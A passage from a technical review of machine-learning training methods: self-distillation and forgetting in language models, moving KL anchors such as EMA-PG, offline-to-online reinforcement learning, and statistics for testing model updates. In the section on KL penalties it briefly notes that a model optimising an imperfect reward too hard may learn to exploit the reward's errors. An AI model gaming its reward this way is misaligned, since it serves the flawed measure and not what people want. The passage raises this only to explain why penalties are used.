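| Programming | 69.9% | 52.6% | 0.02% |

With the fast teacher, the model endlessly repeated the formatting command that boxes the final answer to a maths problem. Maths and science answers require this command, but tool-use answers have a different format. The likely cause is a loop in which the live model overuses the command, the teacher assigns it a higher probability, and the next update makes it more common. Training on tool use before science prevented a complete collapse, but the model still lost most of its tool-use skill.

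Freezing the teacher prevented the collapse but not the forgetting. Accuracy on the tool-use task fell from 48.9% to 37.4% after training on that task itself, then to 9.9% after training on programming. Evidently, a steady teacher can still give targets that damage earlier skills.

GRPO ran at a tenth of SDPO's learning rate, so some of its better retention may reflect smaller steps, although it had no KL penalty to help it. The gap also varied between models. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, SDPO with a frozen teacher started at 46.0% and ended at 45.6%, while GRPO reached 59.9%.

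Mixing the trained weights with the starting ones, as in WiSE-FT, recovered some of the accuracy lost during SDPO training. Maths training with a frozen teacher had lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%, and an equal mix of the old and new weights raised it to 62.3%. The mix also lowered AIME accuracy from 56.4% to 51.7%, still far above the 32.7% measured before training.

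### When the teacher knows too much

SDFT preserved earlier skills over three tasks, while SDPO lost them over four. The experiments also differed in models, tasks and the information in the teacher's prompt, so the teacher's speed is only one possible reason. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that the information in the prompt matters.

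They trained five thinking models, which reason at length before answering, on maths problems with teachers that had seen the full solutions. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell for every model, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. A further comparison used Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the five, which was 37.2% accurate before training:

| Teacher | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
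| Copy of the same model, with the solution | 30.8% |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |

The larger teacher helped only when it was not given the solution. Words such as "wait" or "maybe" often come just before a thinking model checks its work or changes course, so they are less likely when the model already has the answer. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher with the solution lowered the probability of such words, whereas a teacher without the solution had raised it. After training, the live models used fewer of these words, even relative to the length of their answers.

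The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, but with 32,000 or more they did no better, and in some cases worse. An update could therefore pass a test with short answers and still harm the model in normal use. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. Training Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 59.0% compared with 59.1% before, whereas training with thinking on reduced it to 53.2%.

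The effect does not always occur. SDFT improved Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same short answers reduced it to 23.5%. Medical questions may depend less on trying out several lines of reasoning. For a thinking model, an engineer should still test how much information the teacher needs before tuning how fast the teacher's weights change.

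### A theory of self-distillation

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, October 2026) gives a mathematical account of why self-distillation can cause less forgetting. It models reasoning as a walk through a network of states, grouped into clusters. A pretrained model handles routine moves within a cluster well, such as rewriting an equation, but rarely makes the right moves between clusters, which are the hard, essential steps.

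Supervised fine-tuning trains on every move along a correct path for each task. In self-distillation, the teacher's hint lists only the essential moves, so training changes the model only at the states where those moves begin. The routine moves, which earlier tasks may depend on, stay the same.

Under their assumptions, Uemura and Suzuki prove that self-distillation on later tasks never lowers the probability of an essential move that the model learned for an earlier task. They also show that supervised fine-tuning gradually reduces the probability of any old path that conflicts with the new task to zero. Suppose a model solves an old task by ten equally likely paths, and six of them conflict with the new task. After long supervised fine-tuning on the new task, its success rate on the old task is at most about 40%.

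The assumptions exclude the hardest cases. One is that related tasks never require different essential moves from the same state, so old and new knowledge cannot conflict on those moves. This would not hold if the right answers had changed. Another is that each possible move has its own weights, whereas the layers of a real network share weights between many situations.

The theory also does not cover how fast a teacher should move, because its teacher always has the live model's current weights. That choice made training diverge in the SDFT experiments. When Uemura and Suzuki tested a language model, they used a slow copy as the teacher and limited how far the hint could change the teacher's predictions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. Self-distillation preserved the model's performance at algebra, while supervised fine-tuning caused a sharp drop. The result supports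 the idea that local updates protect old skills, but the test used a steadier teacher than the one in the proofs.

### Penalties and anchors

When a language model learns from rewards, the training objective usually includes a KL penalty:

objective = average reward − λ × KL divergence of the live model from the anchor

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the anchor is normally the frozen starting model. A reward is often an imperfect measure of what people want, so a model that optimises it too hard may learn to exploit its errors. Each further step away from the anchor adds a larger penalty, until the added penalty exceeds the added reward.

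A fixed anchor limits good changes as well as bad ones. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) replace it with a slow-moving copy of the live model, a method they call EMA-PG. Unlike target networks in reinforcement learning, this copy supplies no training targets.

Zhang and Ba name two forerunners from 2024, both designed to align language models with human preferences. TR-DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, and WARP, by Ramé and colleagues, also use an averaged anchor. Their penalties compare whole answers, so they penalise each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, whereas EMA-PG penalises each token only for its own divergence. This difference can matter a great deal in long answers. When Zhang and Ba trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, WARP reached 10.6% accuracy and ordinary GRPO reached 31.2%. The result shows that a slow anchor cannot make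 up for an unsuitable penalty, though it is little evidence of how well WARP works for its original purpose.

### When a moving anchor is stable

A live model and an anchor that follow each other could start to swing back and forth. The condition that prevents this follows from a few lines of algebra. Take one direction in which the weights can move. Let h be its curvature, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities change as the weights move that way. Let the gap be the live weights minus the slow copy. For small gaps, the KL divergence is about h × gap² / 2, so its gradient is h × gap. One training step then changes the live weights by

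learning rate × (reward gradient − λ × h × gap)

Meanwhile the slow copy moves (1 − β) × gap toward the old live weights. Subtracting one change from the other gives

new gap = (β − learning rate × λ × h) × old gap + learning rate × reward gradient

Without a reward gradient, the gap dies out only if the factor in front of it lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, because β is. It stays above −1 in every direction if

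learning rate × λ × largest curvature < 1 + β

If the product on the left side is at most β, the gap shrinks smoothly. If it is between β and 1 + β, the gap still shrinks but switches sign at each step in the directions of highest curvature. Above 1 + β, the gap grows. For example, at β = 0.99, a product of 0.5 multiplies the gap by 0.49 at each step, a product of 1.5 by −0.51, and a product of 2.5 by −1.51.

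The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.000001 and λ = 0.001. At β = 0.99, training is then stable if the largest curvature is below 1.99 / 0.000000001, or about two billion. This limit is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and updated the copy only every ten iterations. An engineer can estimate an upper limit for the curvature from the average squared length of the gradient of an answer's log-probability.

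With a fixed anchor, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2, so using a slow copy at β = 0.99 instead barely reduces training stability. A fast copy reduces it more. If the anchor were the live model from one step earlier, the limit would be 1.

### What EMA-PG gained

Zhang and Ba combined the moving anchor with a new way to estimate the KL divergence. GRPO normally estimates it at each position from the one token the model sampled. The new estimator compares the live model and the anchor exactly on the most likely tokens, usually 32 of them, and uses a random sample for the rest, which makes the signal less noisy. Two versions of the estimator measure the divergence in opposite directions, and the one that averages over the anchor's probabilities worked better without further adjustment.

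In the search experiments, the gains from the two changes can be measured separately. The group trained Qwen2.5-3B to use a search engine and tested it on seven sets of questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

| Method | HotpotQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed anchor | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving anchor | 34.5% | 34.8% |
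| Moving anchor and new estimator | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The anchor accounts for 4.8 of the 16.1 points gained on HotpotQA and about a third of the average gain. The rest came with the new estimator, although those runs also used half the learning rate. Even with the new estimator, a copy at β = 0.99 did better than a fixed anchor, so the two changes are not simply substitutes.

In mathematics, *EMA Policy Gradient* trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 40,000 problems. The model's accuracy on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench was 44.6% before training, 50.8% after GRPO and 53.9% after EMA-PG. Average accuracy over six sets of problems was 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with EMA-PG. The paper credits the OlympiadBench gain to the anchor in one place and to both changes together in another, so the anchor's share is uncertain. The moving anchor also improved the chance that at least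 one of 16 attempts was correct, a chance that often falls when training concentrates on a few familiar solutions.

### Drift without a limit

These gains have a cost. With a fixed anchor, the pull back toward the starting model grows until it balances the reward, and the live model stops. A moving anchor follows the live model, so the gap settles at

learning rate × reward gradient / (1 − β + learning rate × λ × h)

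and both models then keep moving at (1 − β) × gap per step. Suppose that the reward pushes the weights by 1 at every step and that learning rate × λ × h is 0.01. The table shows how far the live model travels from its starting point.

| Anchor | After 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Slow copy, β = 0.99 | 9.6 | 72 | 525 | 5,025 |
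| Slow copy, β = 0.999 | 9.6 | 64 | 174 | 992 |
| Starting model, fixed | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |

EMA-PG's usual setting is closest to the third row, because updating a copy with β = 0.99 every ten iterations is roughly the same as updating one with β = 0.999 every iteration. In the long run, such an anchor slows the model's movement to a tenth of the speed it would have without a penalty, but never stops it.

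Whether the extra distance from the starting model helps depends on the reward. In mathematics and question answering, a program can check the final answer, so improvements can accumulate with little risk. But a learned reward that slightly favours long answers would keep pushing the model toward longer ones, and a moving anchor would shift with it. The KL divergence from the anchor would stay low throughout, so an engineer should also monitor the divergence from the starting model.

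Like other penalties on change, a fixed or moving anchor does little in the first few steps. In the table, either kind has removed only 4% of the movement after ten steps. If the first rounds of data are small and biased, a smaller learning rate or fewer steps would protect the model more.

A second, weaker penalty tied to the starting model would limit the drift, even with a faulty reward. In the example, a penalty a tenth as strong as the original would stop the live model at a distance of 1,000, which leaves much more room to adapt than the 100 allowed by the usual fixed anchor. These distances come from the same simplified arithmetic, so the strength of the second penalty would need testing on the real model. The usual fixed anchor is safer if the reward comes from a learned model that few people have checked.

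## Moving an agent from recorded to live experience

Engineers often train a reinforcement-learning agent on recorded experience first, because trial and error on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. The agent then starts acting and keeps learning from the results. Researchers call this offline-to-online reinforcement learning. Performance often collapses soon after live training begins, even though most such agents already train with a slow-moving copy of their weights.

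### Learning values from estimates

Most of these agents have two main parts. The policy chooses actions. The critic is a network that estimates the value of an action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Recordings do not show how the current policy would have continued after each step, so the critic trains toward a target that depends partly on its own estimates:

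target = reward + γ × estimated value of the policy's next action

The discount γ is usually about 0.99. If a step earned a reward of 1 and the critic's estimate for the next action is 50, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, and only the 1 comes from experience. The policy is trained to choose actions with high critic estimates, so the critic's errors affect how the agent behaves.

If the live weights supply the targets, every update also moves the targets, and the estimated values can diverge. Suppose a single weight w sets the estimated values of two situations, w for A and 2w for B. The data contain only unrewarded steps from A to B, and nothing about what happens after B. Both true values are zero. With γ = 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so an update that raises w also raises the target. The table starts from w = 1, and each update moves w a tenth of the way to the target.

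| What supplies the targets | w after 100 updates | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Live weights | About 11,500 | About 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Slow copy, β = 0.995 | 2.9 | 165 |
| Frozen copy | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The slow copy, or target network, greatly slows the runaway but does not stop it. Freezing the copy stops the runaway, but at a wrong value. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that with an exactly frozen target network, the live critic and its copy cannot both converge to the right values. The critic needs experience of B, and a target network gives the agent time to collect it.

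Updating the target network slowly also delays learning. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) compared the live weights of deep Q-networks with the target network between refreshes on four small video games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the live weights were closer to the next version of the target network than the current version was. Their method trains on the examples where the live network and its copy give the most similar targets, and raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%. Those agents learned from live experience from the start. Just after a switch from recorded data, agreement would be a weaker sign of a good target, because both networks start with the same weights and therefore the same errors.

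### Why performance drops

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple choice between turning left and turning right. The numbers used here are not from the paper. Suppose an agent knows that turning left is worth 8. Turning right leads to a room that the recordings never show, where the critic values one action at 20 although it is really worth 2. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the turn itself, the target for turning right is 0.9 × 20 = 18 when the agent first tries it. The policy switches to turning right, and the agent performs badly until the critic learns what the room is worth.

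A target network prolongs this error because it starts as a copy of the critic trained on the recordings. Suppose the live critic immediately corrects the room's value to 2, and averaging the weights averages the values, as it does when the values are stored in a table. The targets then favour turning right for another 192 updates at β = 0.995, compared with 19 at β = 0.95.

The critic can also undervalue actions. Many methods for learning from recordings deliberately lower the value of unfamiliar actions to keep the policy close to what the recordings show. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that these low values then enter the targets for live steps. Good actions lose value because the critic has learned from too little data about what follows them, which the group calls a "downward spiral". Whether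 the critic starts out too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends partly on how engineers trained it.

In a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard methods fell to near zero and never recovered when the methods trained on live data alone. The critic's error grew on the recorded data but stayed small on the live data, so checking the error on live data alone would not have revealed the problem.

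Other drops are temporary, like the stability gap. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 24 runs that took a median of 12,000 live steps, and at most 38,000, to return to their original performance. A target network with β = 0.995 cannot preserve the starting critic for that long. With one update per step, the starting weights make up half of the target network after 138 steps and less than 1% after 919.

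### Mixing recorded and live data

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, measured how much live experience differs from recorded experience. They trained a generative network on recordings of a simulated running robot that moved at random, then used it to estimate how likely other steps were under the distribution of those recordings. Steps that a trained agent collected live had clearly different likelihoods from recorded steps left out of the network's training.

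The group also fine-tuned an agent that had learned from recordings of moderately good running. When it was trained on live data alone, its average score fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Putting all the data in one pool and sampling uniformly from it avoided the initial fall but slowed learning. If a pool holds a million recorded steps and 10,000 live ones, only about 1% of each batch is live.

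Lee and colleagues therefore sampled each step in proportion to

frequency in the live data / frequency in the recordings

A separate network estimates this ratio. A recorded step with a ratio of 2 enters training four times as often as one with a ratio of 0.5. The share of recorded steps in training soon fell when the recordings showed random movement, but throughout training the agent kept using recordings that included expert movement.

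The group's other remedy was to use several cautious critics, each trained to give unfamiliar actions low values. Lee and colleagues first compared one cautious critic with an ordinary one for the same policy. On recordings of moderate and expert running, the agent with the ordinary critic lost its good policy, and its average score fell to zero at one point. A single cautious critic may still overrate some unfamiliar actions, so they averaged the values from five. Larger sets made fine-tuning more stable but required more computation.

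Caution can also prevent learning. Wang and colleagues tested several methods that failed to prevent drops from a near-optimal policy, including one with ten cautious critics. Ensembles that stayed cautious about unseen situations during live training could prevent the drop, but the agent then often stopped improving.

A simpler way to mix the data is to take half of every batch from the recordings. Cal-QL does this with a pretrained agent and calibrates the agent's cautious values against a reference level so that they don't become far too low. RLPD mixes the data in the same way but starts from random weights. On three tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD learned more efficiently than Cal-QL, even though only Cal-QL was pretrained. Keeping the old data protects the early rounds, but continuing to train cautiously on them can waste much of the benefit of pretraining. Keeping the data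 also means storing the recordings and processing them again.

### Collecting live data before the first update

Zhou and colleagues proposed warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), which discards the recordings:

1. The pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps without any updates.
2. Those steps become the first training data.
3. The policy and critic then train on live data with an ordinary algorithm, without the caution used in pretraining, and make four updates per live step.

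The critic learns from the warm-up data what happens under the current policy. These data worked better than the same number of steps from the recordings, so their relevance matters as well as their quantity. Without the warm-up, performance was worse or much more variable in three environments.

The group also tested WSRL on a real robot arm inserting a block's pegs into matching holes. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of live operation, 11 of them for the warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A competing system that learned from the same recordings without pretraining still failed every attempt after 50 minutes. This was only one task, but the warm-up is evidently a small burden when 5,000 steps take minutes. It would be a far greater burden in a system that takes one step an hour.

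The warm-up seems to help recovery more than it prevents the drop. Performance with WSRL still fell at first in the original experiments. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found that no warm-up length they tried reliably prevented early collapse across their tasks. Changing the number of updates per step, batch size, learning rates or network width did not reliably help either. When they penalised the critic for departing from its pretrained version, it changed more slowly but performance still collapsed, so protecting the critic alone may not be enough.

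More live data may help if the engineer uses them to pre-train a critic. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a phase for this before ordinary fine-tuning. Lengthening the phase from 6,250 to 25,000 steps raised the total score on a set of simulated robot tasks from 861 to 934. Extending it to 100,000 steps added only seven more points.

### Limiting changes to the policy

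An engineer can also protect the policy by penalising it for departing from earlier behaviour. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues proposed adjusting the strength of such an imitation penalty according to the agent's performance and the stability of its training. If recent scores fall, the penalty increases. This avoids a fixed schedule, but the controller can respond only after the score has dropped, and a few unlucky attempts may increase the penalty even when the policy has not got worse.

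*ANCHOR* penalises the KL divergence from the pretrained policy, as some methods for language models do, and steadily reduces the penalty to zero. It also keeps only a little of the critic's earlier conservatism. On six simulated robot tasks, the method greatly reduced early collapse and gave the best average final success rate. Keeping the penalty at full strength also protected performance in the early rounds but could limit later improvement, while removing it from the start led to large drops in performance.

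The penalty's benefit depended on starting with a good policy. When Cho and colleagues began with weaker policies, the penalty made less difference to the early drop. In a very large maze, their agent finished below its starting performance even though the penalty lasted for the whole run. Keeping an agent near its old behaviour does not help it find a route that the old policy never found.

It also matters which behaviour the agent imitates. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with a separate network that learns to imitate the recorded actions. In one version, this network proposes several actions and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. If the network keeps imitating after the recordings become unavailable, it learns from the agent's own recent actions instead. Its proposals become less varied, so the critic has fewer alternatives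 to compare. This resembles the feedback between a live model and a moving teacher.

The group's remedy was to freeze the proposal network and keep training the critic. They varied when imitation stopped during a million live steps on two tasks, moving cubes with a robot arm and moving a ball with a four-legged robot:

| When imitation stops | Success with the cubes | Success with the ball |
|---|---|---|
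| Immediately | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Varying the strength of the imitation loss from a tenth to ten times its normal value did not prevent the collapse. Collecting 25,000 live steps beforehand prevented it, but agents that stopped imitating still learned much more.

Freezing the network worked only when it could represent several good actions for the same situation. When Islam and colleagues used a simpler network that could represent only one cluster of actions, performance collapsed. Even a flexible frozen network limits the agent, which can choose only among the actions the network proposes.

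### Letting the new policy act gradually

Another approach controls how often the new policy acts. Jump-Start, introduced by Uchendu and colleagues, pairs a pretrained guide policy with an exploration policy that learns live. In a task of 1,000 steps, the guide might take the first 999 and the exploration policy only the last. If the results are good enough, the exploration policy takes over earlier in the next attempts. Starting with the last steps limits the harm from the exploration policy's mistakes, because a mistake at the beginning can put the agent in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the attempt.

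The difficulty is choosing the threshold at which results are good enough. Wang and colleagues found that a near-optimal starting policy needed a stricter threshold than a mediocre one. An engineer would normally have to try several thresholds on the live system to find the right one, which defeats the purpose of a careful start.

Automatic Jump Start replaces the threshold with an estimate of the combined policy's score. The estimate comes from a separate critic, trained first on the recordings and then on live data. The exploration policy gets more steps when the combined policy looks at least as good as the pretrained policy. The guide also continues to learn, using a cautious algorithm.

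The group tested this on three simulated robots, using recordings of three quality levels for each. The worst drop in performance was only slightly larger than with cautious training alone, and the final improvement was similar to that of an ordinary algorithm that suffered much larger drops. On one robot, the exploration policy's share settled at fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps when the starting policy was near-optimal, but grew quickly when the starting policy was mediocre.

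This is the most direct way to limit the harm an untested policy can do, but it slows exploration near the start of each task and requires tasks with a clear beginning and end. The decision to hand over control also depends on another learned value estimate, so an error in that estimate could cause the handover to happen too soon.

### Protecting the stronger source

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing between these remedies. An agent starts with knowledge from its pretrained policy and from the recordings. The engineer should compare the policy's average score with that of the recorded attempts and protect whichever source scores higher.

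The higher of these two scores is the baseline. Li and colleagues then define:

stability = worst score during fine-tuning − baseline

plasticity = best score − worst score

It follows that

best score = baseline + stability + plasticity

Suppose the baseline is 60, the worst score is 35 and the best is 80. Stability is 35 − 60 = −25, and plasticity is 80 − 35 = 45. Adding both to the baseline gives the best score, 60 − 25 + 45 = 80. Stability cannot be higher than zero.

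The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used by itself to predict anything. Plasticity also includes recovery from the agent's own mistakes. An agent that started at 60, never fell below it and reached 80 would have a plasticity of only 20, although it reached the same score more safely. If the starting policy scores 20 and the recordings average 60, stability is already −40 before the first update. An engineer should therefore also record how far the score falls below the starting policy's.

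The useful part is the prediction about which methods work best in three regimes:

- Superior: the policy is stronger than the recordings, so methods that protect the policy should do better.
- Comparable: the two are about equally strong, so both kinds of method should do about equally well.
- Inferior: the policy is weaker than the recordings, so methods that keep using the recordings should do better.

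To test this, Li and colleagues combined 21 sets of recordings with three pretraining methods, for 63 settings, and ran each with ten random seeds. They protected the policy either with a 5,000-step warm-up or by continuing the cautious training used in the offline phase. To protect the knowledge in the recordings, they drew half of each batch from the recordings, with or without resetting the networks to random weights. In each setting, they compared the better method for protecting the policy with the better method for protecting the knowledge in the recordings.

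| Regime | Settings | Protecting the policy did better | No clear difference | Using the recordings did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparable | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Inferior | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule's predictions matched 45 of the 63 results. In three of the others, the opposite kind of method won, and the remaining 15 were smaller mismatches, such as a tie where the rule predicted a winner. Always predicting that protecting the policy works better would have matched only 27.

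The rule works well when one source is clearly stronger, but it matched only two of the eight comparable settings. The count also depends on the margin used to define "comparable", which in the main analysis was 5 points on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. With a margin of 10 points, only 37 results matched.

The right remedy depends on how the pretrained policy's score compares with that of the recordings. In one kitchen task, the recorded attempts averaged 59 points. One pretraining method produced a policy that scored 76, so the rule favours protecting the policy. Another produced a policy that scored 13, so the rule favours the recordings. An engineer has to run the policy live to measure its score, but a warm-up already does this. The critic's values are a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues used them to predict which regime each setting belonged to, 51% of the predictions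 were right and 30% were the opposite of the result.

The experiments also show how much protection slows learning. The next table gives averages for the 32 settings with a stronger policy. Drops are relative to the baseline, and the gain is the best score so far minus the baseline.

| Method | Deepest drop in 50,000 steps | Gain by 50,000 | Deepest drop in 500,000 steps | Gain by 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
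| Ordinary live training | 35 | 17 | 40 | 43 |
| Warm-up | 33 | 17 | 39 | 47 |
| Cautious training | 16 | 13 | 20 | 32 |
| Half recorded data | 29 | 16 | 38 | 42 |
| Half recorded data, after a reset | 62 | −3 | 62 | 40 |
| Half recorded data and cautious training | 7 | 13 | 12 | 27 |

The warm-up barely reduced the average drop, which agrees with the results from *ANCHOR*, but it led to the largest final gain. Combining recorded data with cautious training reduced the drop by far the most but led to the smallest final gain. Results varied a lot between settings, so small differences in the table mean little. The warm-up is the better choice for a robot in a simulator, but an engineer working on a heating system in an occupied hospital might reasonably accept slower improvement in return for a smaller drop.

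When the recordings were better than the pretrained policy, protecting that policy hurt performance. After 500,000 steps, the best score with a warm-up averaged 18 points below the baseline. When half the training data were recorded, the best score was 2 points above the baseline, and with a reset as well it was 10 above. In one such case, the warm-up agent's critic also became wildly inaccurate on the recorded data. But a reset discards the pretrained policy, so the engineer needs somewhere safe to train its replacement.

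The average score of the recordings is a crude measure of how useful they are for training. A set of mostly failed attempts may still contain one excellent attempt, or may cover many situations that the policy will encounter later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can matter, but leave the question to future work.

### The critic and its copy at the changeover

An engineer can keep a good policy and train a new critic for it. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, gave agents the same pretrained policy and either a pretrained critic or one with random weights. On six robot tasks, pretraining the critic gave little or no lasting benefit and sometimes slowed learning. The pretrained critic estimates how well the old policy's actions turn out, but fine-tuning needs estimates for a better policy.

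These agents kept the recorded data, which makes a new critic easier to train. Zhou and colleagues, who discarded their recorded data, found that a pretrained critic did help in maze tasks, where the recordings covered many situations. Dong and colleagues used the recordings to train several policies instead of a critic, then let each policy act live to collect more varied experience for the critic. Their method performed 26% better on average than an ordinary pretrained critic.

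A new critic may need very little preparation. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains one during a warm-up that takes 0.5% of all training steps. Letting the barely trained critic influence the policy during the warm-up generally improved later results. Replacing the critic also requires replacing its target network, or the targets will continue to come from the old values.

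The best decay at the changeover remains uncertain for an agent that keeps its critic. Li and colleagues used β = 0.995 in all their experiments, and Cho and colleagues do not include the decay in their list of possible remedies. A much slower target network would preserve the starting critic for longer, but it would also delay learning about rewards. Retaining half of the starting weights after 12,000 updates would require a β of about 0.99994. In a simple table of values, a reward affects the values of earlier actions one step at a time, and the slow copy adds its lag at every step. For a reward ten steps away, the total delay would average about 170,000 updates, compared with 2,000 at β = 0.995. A neural network can learn the earlier values faster because situations share weights, but the slow target network would still delay the correction of wrong values. An engineer who wants to protect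 the starting policy through the first 12,000 steps should therefore leave the decay near its usual value and use a fading penalty or a gradual handover instead.

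## Testing each update, and a worked plan

An engineer must notice that an update has done damage before choosing among these remedies. Accuracy on the latest training data is a poor way to detect damage because those data share the bias that caused it. Useful tests need cases that the loop did not select, frequent measurement, and a rule written in advance for when a new model may replace the old one.

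### Two sets of test cases

Each round of testing should include the same set of cases from the old distribution, to show what the model has forgotten. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026), language models learn one task after another, and after each task the researchers compare the model with the original on a fixed reference set used only for monitoring.

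The other set should be a random sample of the inputs the model will get from now on, with correct labels. For a compiler, that means timing some randomly chosen programs, and for an image classifier it means asking a person to label some randomly chosen pictures. Neither set can be used for training, or it will no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar cases.

Results on both sets need to be broken down by class or condition, because the average can rise even as the model stops recognising half of its classes. How often the model predicts each class is also worth recording, since counting predictions requires no labels.

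### Measuring the worst moment

The stability gap can open and close between two tests. When De Lange and colleagues taught a network to recognise handwritten digits, two new digits at a time, its lowest measured accuracy on earlier digits averaged 73.0% when they tested after every gradient step, but 91.3% when they tested every hundred steps. To save computation, Pusch and colleagues tested their agents often just after each change of task and then every 250 steps. Another option is to test a saved snapshot on a second machine while training continues.

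De Lange and colleagues proposed several measures for such tests. Suppose a model has learned two older tasks, A and B, and is now learning a third. The table shows an invented series of six tests.

| Test | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the update) | 94% | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| 2 | 78% | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 83% | 80% | 80% |
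| 4 | 89% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 92% | 88% | 86% |

Minimum accuracy is the lowest accuracy on each old task since the model learned it, averaged over the old tasks. In this series it is (78 + 80)/2 = 79%. The average accuracy on A and B in a single test never falls below 81%, because the two tasks reach their lowest points at different times.

Worst-case accuracy, which also counts the newest task, is 1/3 × 86 + 2/3 × 79 = 81.3%. The ordinary average at the last test is 88.7%.

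Windowed forgetting is the largest fall in accuracy within any run of w consecutive tests. With w = 3, it is 16 points for A (94 to 78) and 8 points for B (88 to 80), an average of 12. With w = 6, B's rises to 10 points, because the longer window covers its whole decline from 90% to 80%. A short window detects sudden drops, and a long one also detects gradual decline. The measure doesn't require the data to be divided into tasks, so it suits a continuous stream. Testing only before and after the update would have shown a loss of 2 points on each old task.

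These measures exaggerate the damage if the test set is small, because the lowest of many noisy results is usually lower than the true minimum. On a harder set of images, De Lange and colleagues measured windowed forgetting of 64.2 points with all the test images, 64.6 with 1,000 images per task, and 71.6 with 100. They drew a new sample for each test. Using the same cases every time removes some of this noise, though a small set may still be unrepresentative.

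### Comparing models on the same cases

Suppose an old and a new model classify the same 400 pictures as sound or defective, and disagree on 40 of them. The new model is right on 26 of those and the old one on 14, so the new model is ahead by 12 pictures, or 3 points. The pictures on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If d is the share of disagreements and n the number of cases, the standard error of the difference is approximately

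√(d/n) = √(0.10/400) ≈ 1.6 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the new model's lead is 3 ± 3.1 points and could be due to chance. Testing two models on separate sets of 400 pictures, with each model 90% accurate, would give a larger standard error of 2.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models case by case wherever possible.

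Small drops are easy to miss with 400 cases. By Miller's formula, a test that detects a true difference of δ four times out of five needs

n = 7.85 × d/δ²

If the versions before and after an update disagree on 10% of cases, the test needs about 870 cases to reliably detect a drop of 3 points, and about 7,850 to detect a drop of 1 point. With 400 cases, the smallest drop it would reliably detect is 4.4 points.

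The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 400 pictures show 100 objects from four angles each, and a model is always right or wrong about all four together, there are only 100 independent cases and the standard error doubles to 3.2 points. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

The 14 pictures that only the old model classified correctly are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides their number by the total number of cases, which gives a rate of 3.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of cases that the old model got right, so its rate is always at least as high. Negative flips matter when people rely on particular answers, even if average accuracy has improved.

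*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) points out that only the cases where the two models disagree need labels, because the other cases cannot change the difference in accuracy. In the example, that is 40 labels instead of 400. These labels show which model is better but not how accurate either one is.

### Repeated tests and gradual decline

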